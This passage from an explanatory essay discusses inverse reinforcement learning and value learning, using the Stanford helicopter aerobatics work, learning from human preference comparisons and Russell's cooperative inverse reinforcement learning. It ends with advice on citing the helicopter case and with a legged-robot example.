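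The trajectory algorithm had an assumption of this kind. It treated what the demonstrations had in common as the pilot's intention and the variation between them as error. This is quite reasonable for a skilled pilot, whose advice could correct it where it failed, but much less reasonable for people in general. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Robert Wiblin, recalls Christian's example of an alcoholic, from whose behaviour a machine would learn that drinking is one of his goals. If he drinks almost every evening, the helicopter's rule would count the drinking as what he wants and the occasional sober evening as an error.

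One reply is that people solve this problem all the time. Christian describes how children of about 18 months, seeing an adult fail to reach a clothes peg, pick it up and hand it over. They infer the adult's aim from a failed action, as observers of an imperfect pilot must. This is good evidence that workable assumptions exist, at least for simple actions. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the children already have these assumptions, and engineers would still have to build them into a machine.

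Engineers usually assume that people choose better actions more often, with random lapses, and maximum-entropy methods use this model. But if the expert's mistakes don't fit it, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 result guarantees only the best-fitting weights, which need not be the expert's. For the pilot in the second row of the table, more flights would bring the estimated ratio closer to 2, when the true ratio is 1. The uniqueness results of Cao and colleagues (2025) and Jin and colleagues (2026) don't help here, because their experts minimise the cost exactly.

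A system could also rely less on watching people. Christian regards a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and others as a key link between the helicopter and modern alignment work. A person who could neither perform nor describe a backflip compared pairs of video clips of a simulated robot. After about 900 comparisons, which took about an hour, the robot could do a backflip. Wiblin also mentions letting people inspect the values a system has attributed to them and reject the wrong ones.

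Comparisons and corrections are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to them as well. Christian doubts that the method would extend easily to choosing which of two imagined newspaper front pages from 2030 shows a happier world. In practice, though, a second kind of evidence is useful because it has different errors. For example, a pilot's slow reactions affect how he flies a flip but not how he judges one on video. The most useful lesson from the helicopter for value learning seems to be that the demonstrations worked well when combined with the pilot's explicit statements and other people's judgement.

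In Russell's cooperative game, the person has a reason to teach the robot. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert acts as if nobody were learning from him. Russell points out that a surgeon with a student will explain what she is doing and show which errors to avoid, and an algorithm built on that assumption would draw the wrong conclusions from her behaviour. Like the surgeon, the helicopter pilot was teaching, repeating manoeuvres for the recording and giving advice. But a robot in the cooperative game still needs a model of how the person chooses what to show it. Russell acknowledges that the existing proofs allow for some random errors and that real people are much more complicated.

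### How to cite the case

An accurate citation has to separate the target from the weights and say who chose each. One sentence is enough:

Between 2006 and 2010, a Stanford group flew helicopter aerobatics using dynamics models fitted to flight data. The later work also used target trajectories inferred from a pilot's demonstrations. In 2006, people set the cost weights by hand, using the pilot's flying as a guide, because the weights from inverse reinforcement learning were often unsafe to fly.

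The four-legged robot in Ge's slides is an example of inferred weights on a real machine. Its reward function traded off 25 features, about as many as the helicopter's. The researchers marked the best path for the body across a fairly simple board, along with about 20 of the best footholds, and the algorithm learned the weights from these choices. They then had the robot plan its way across terrain not used in training.
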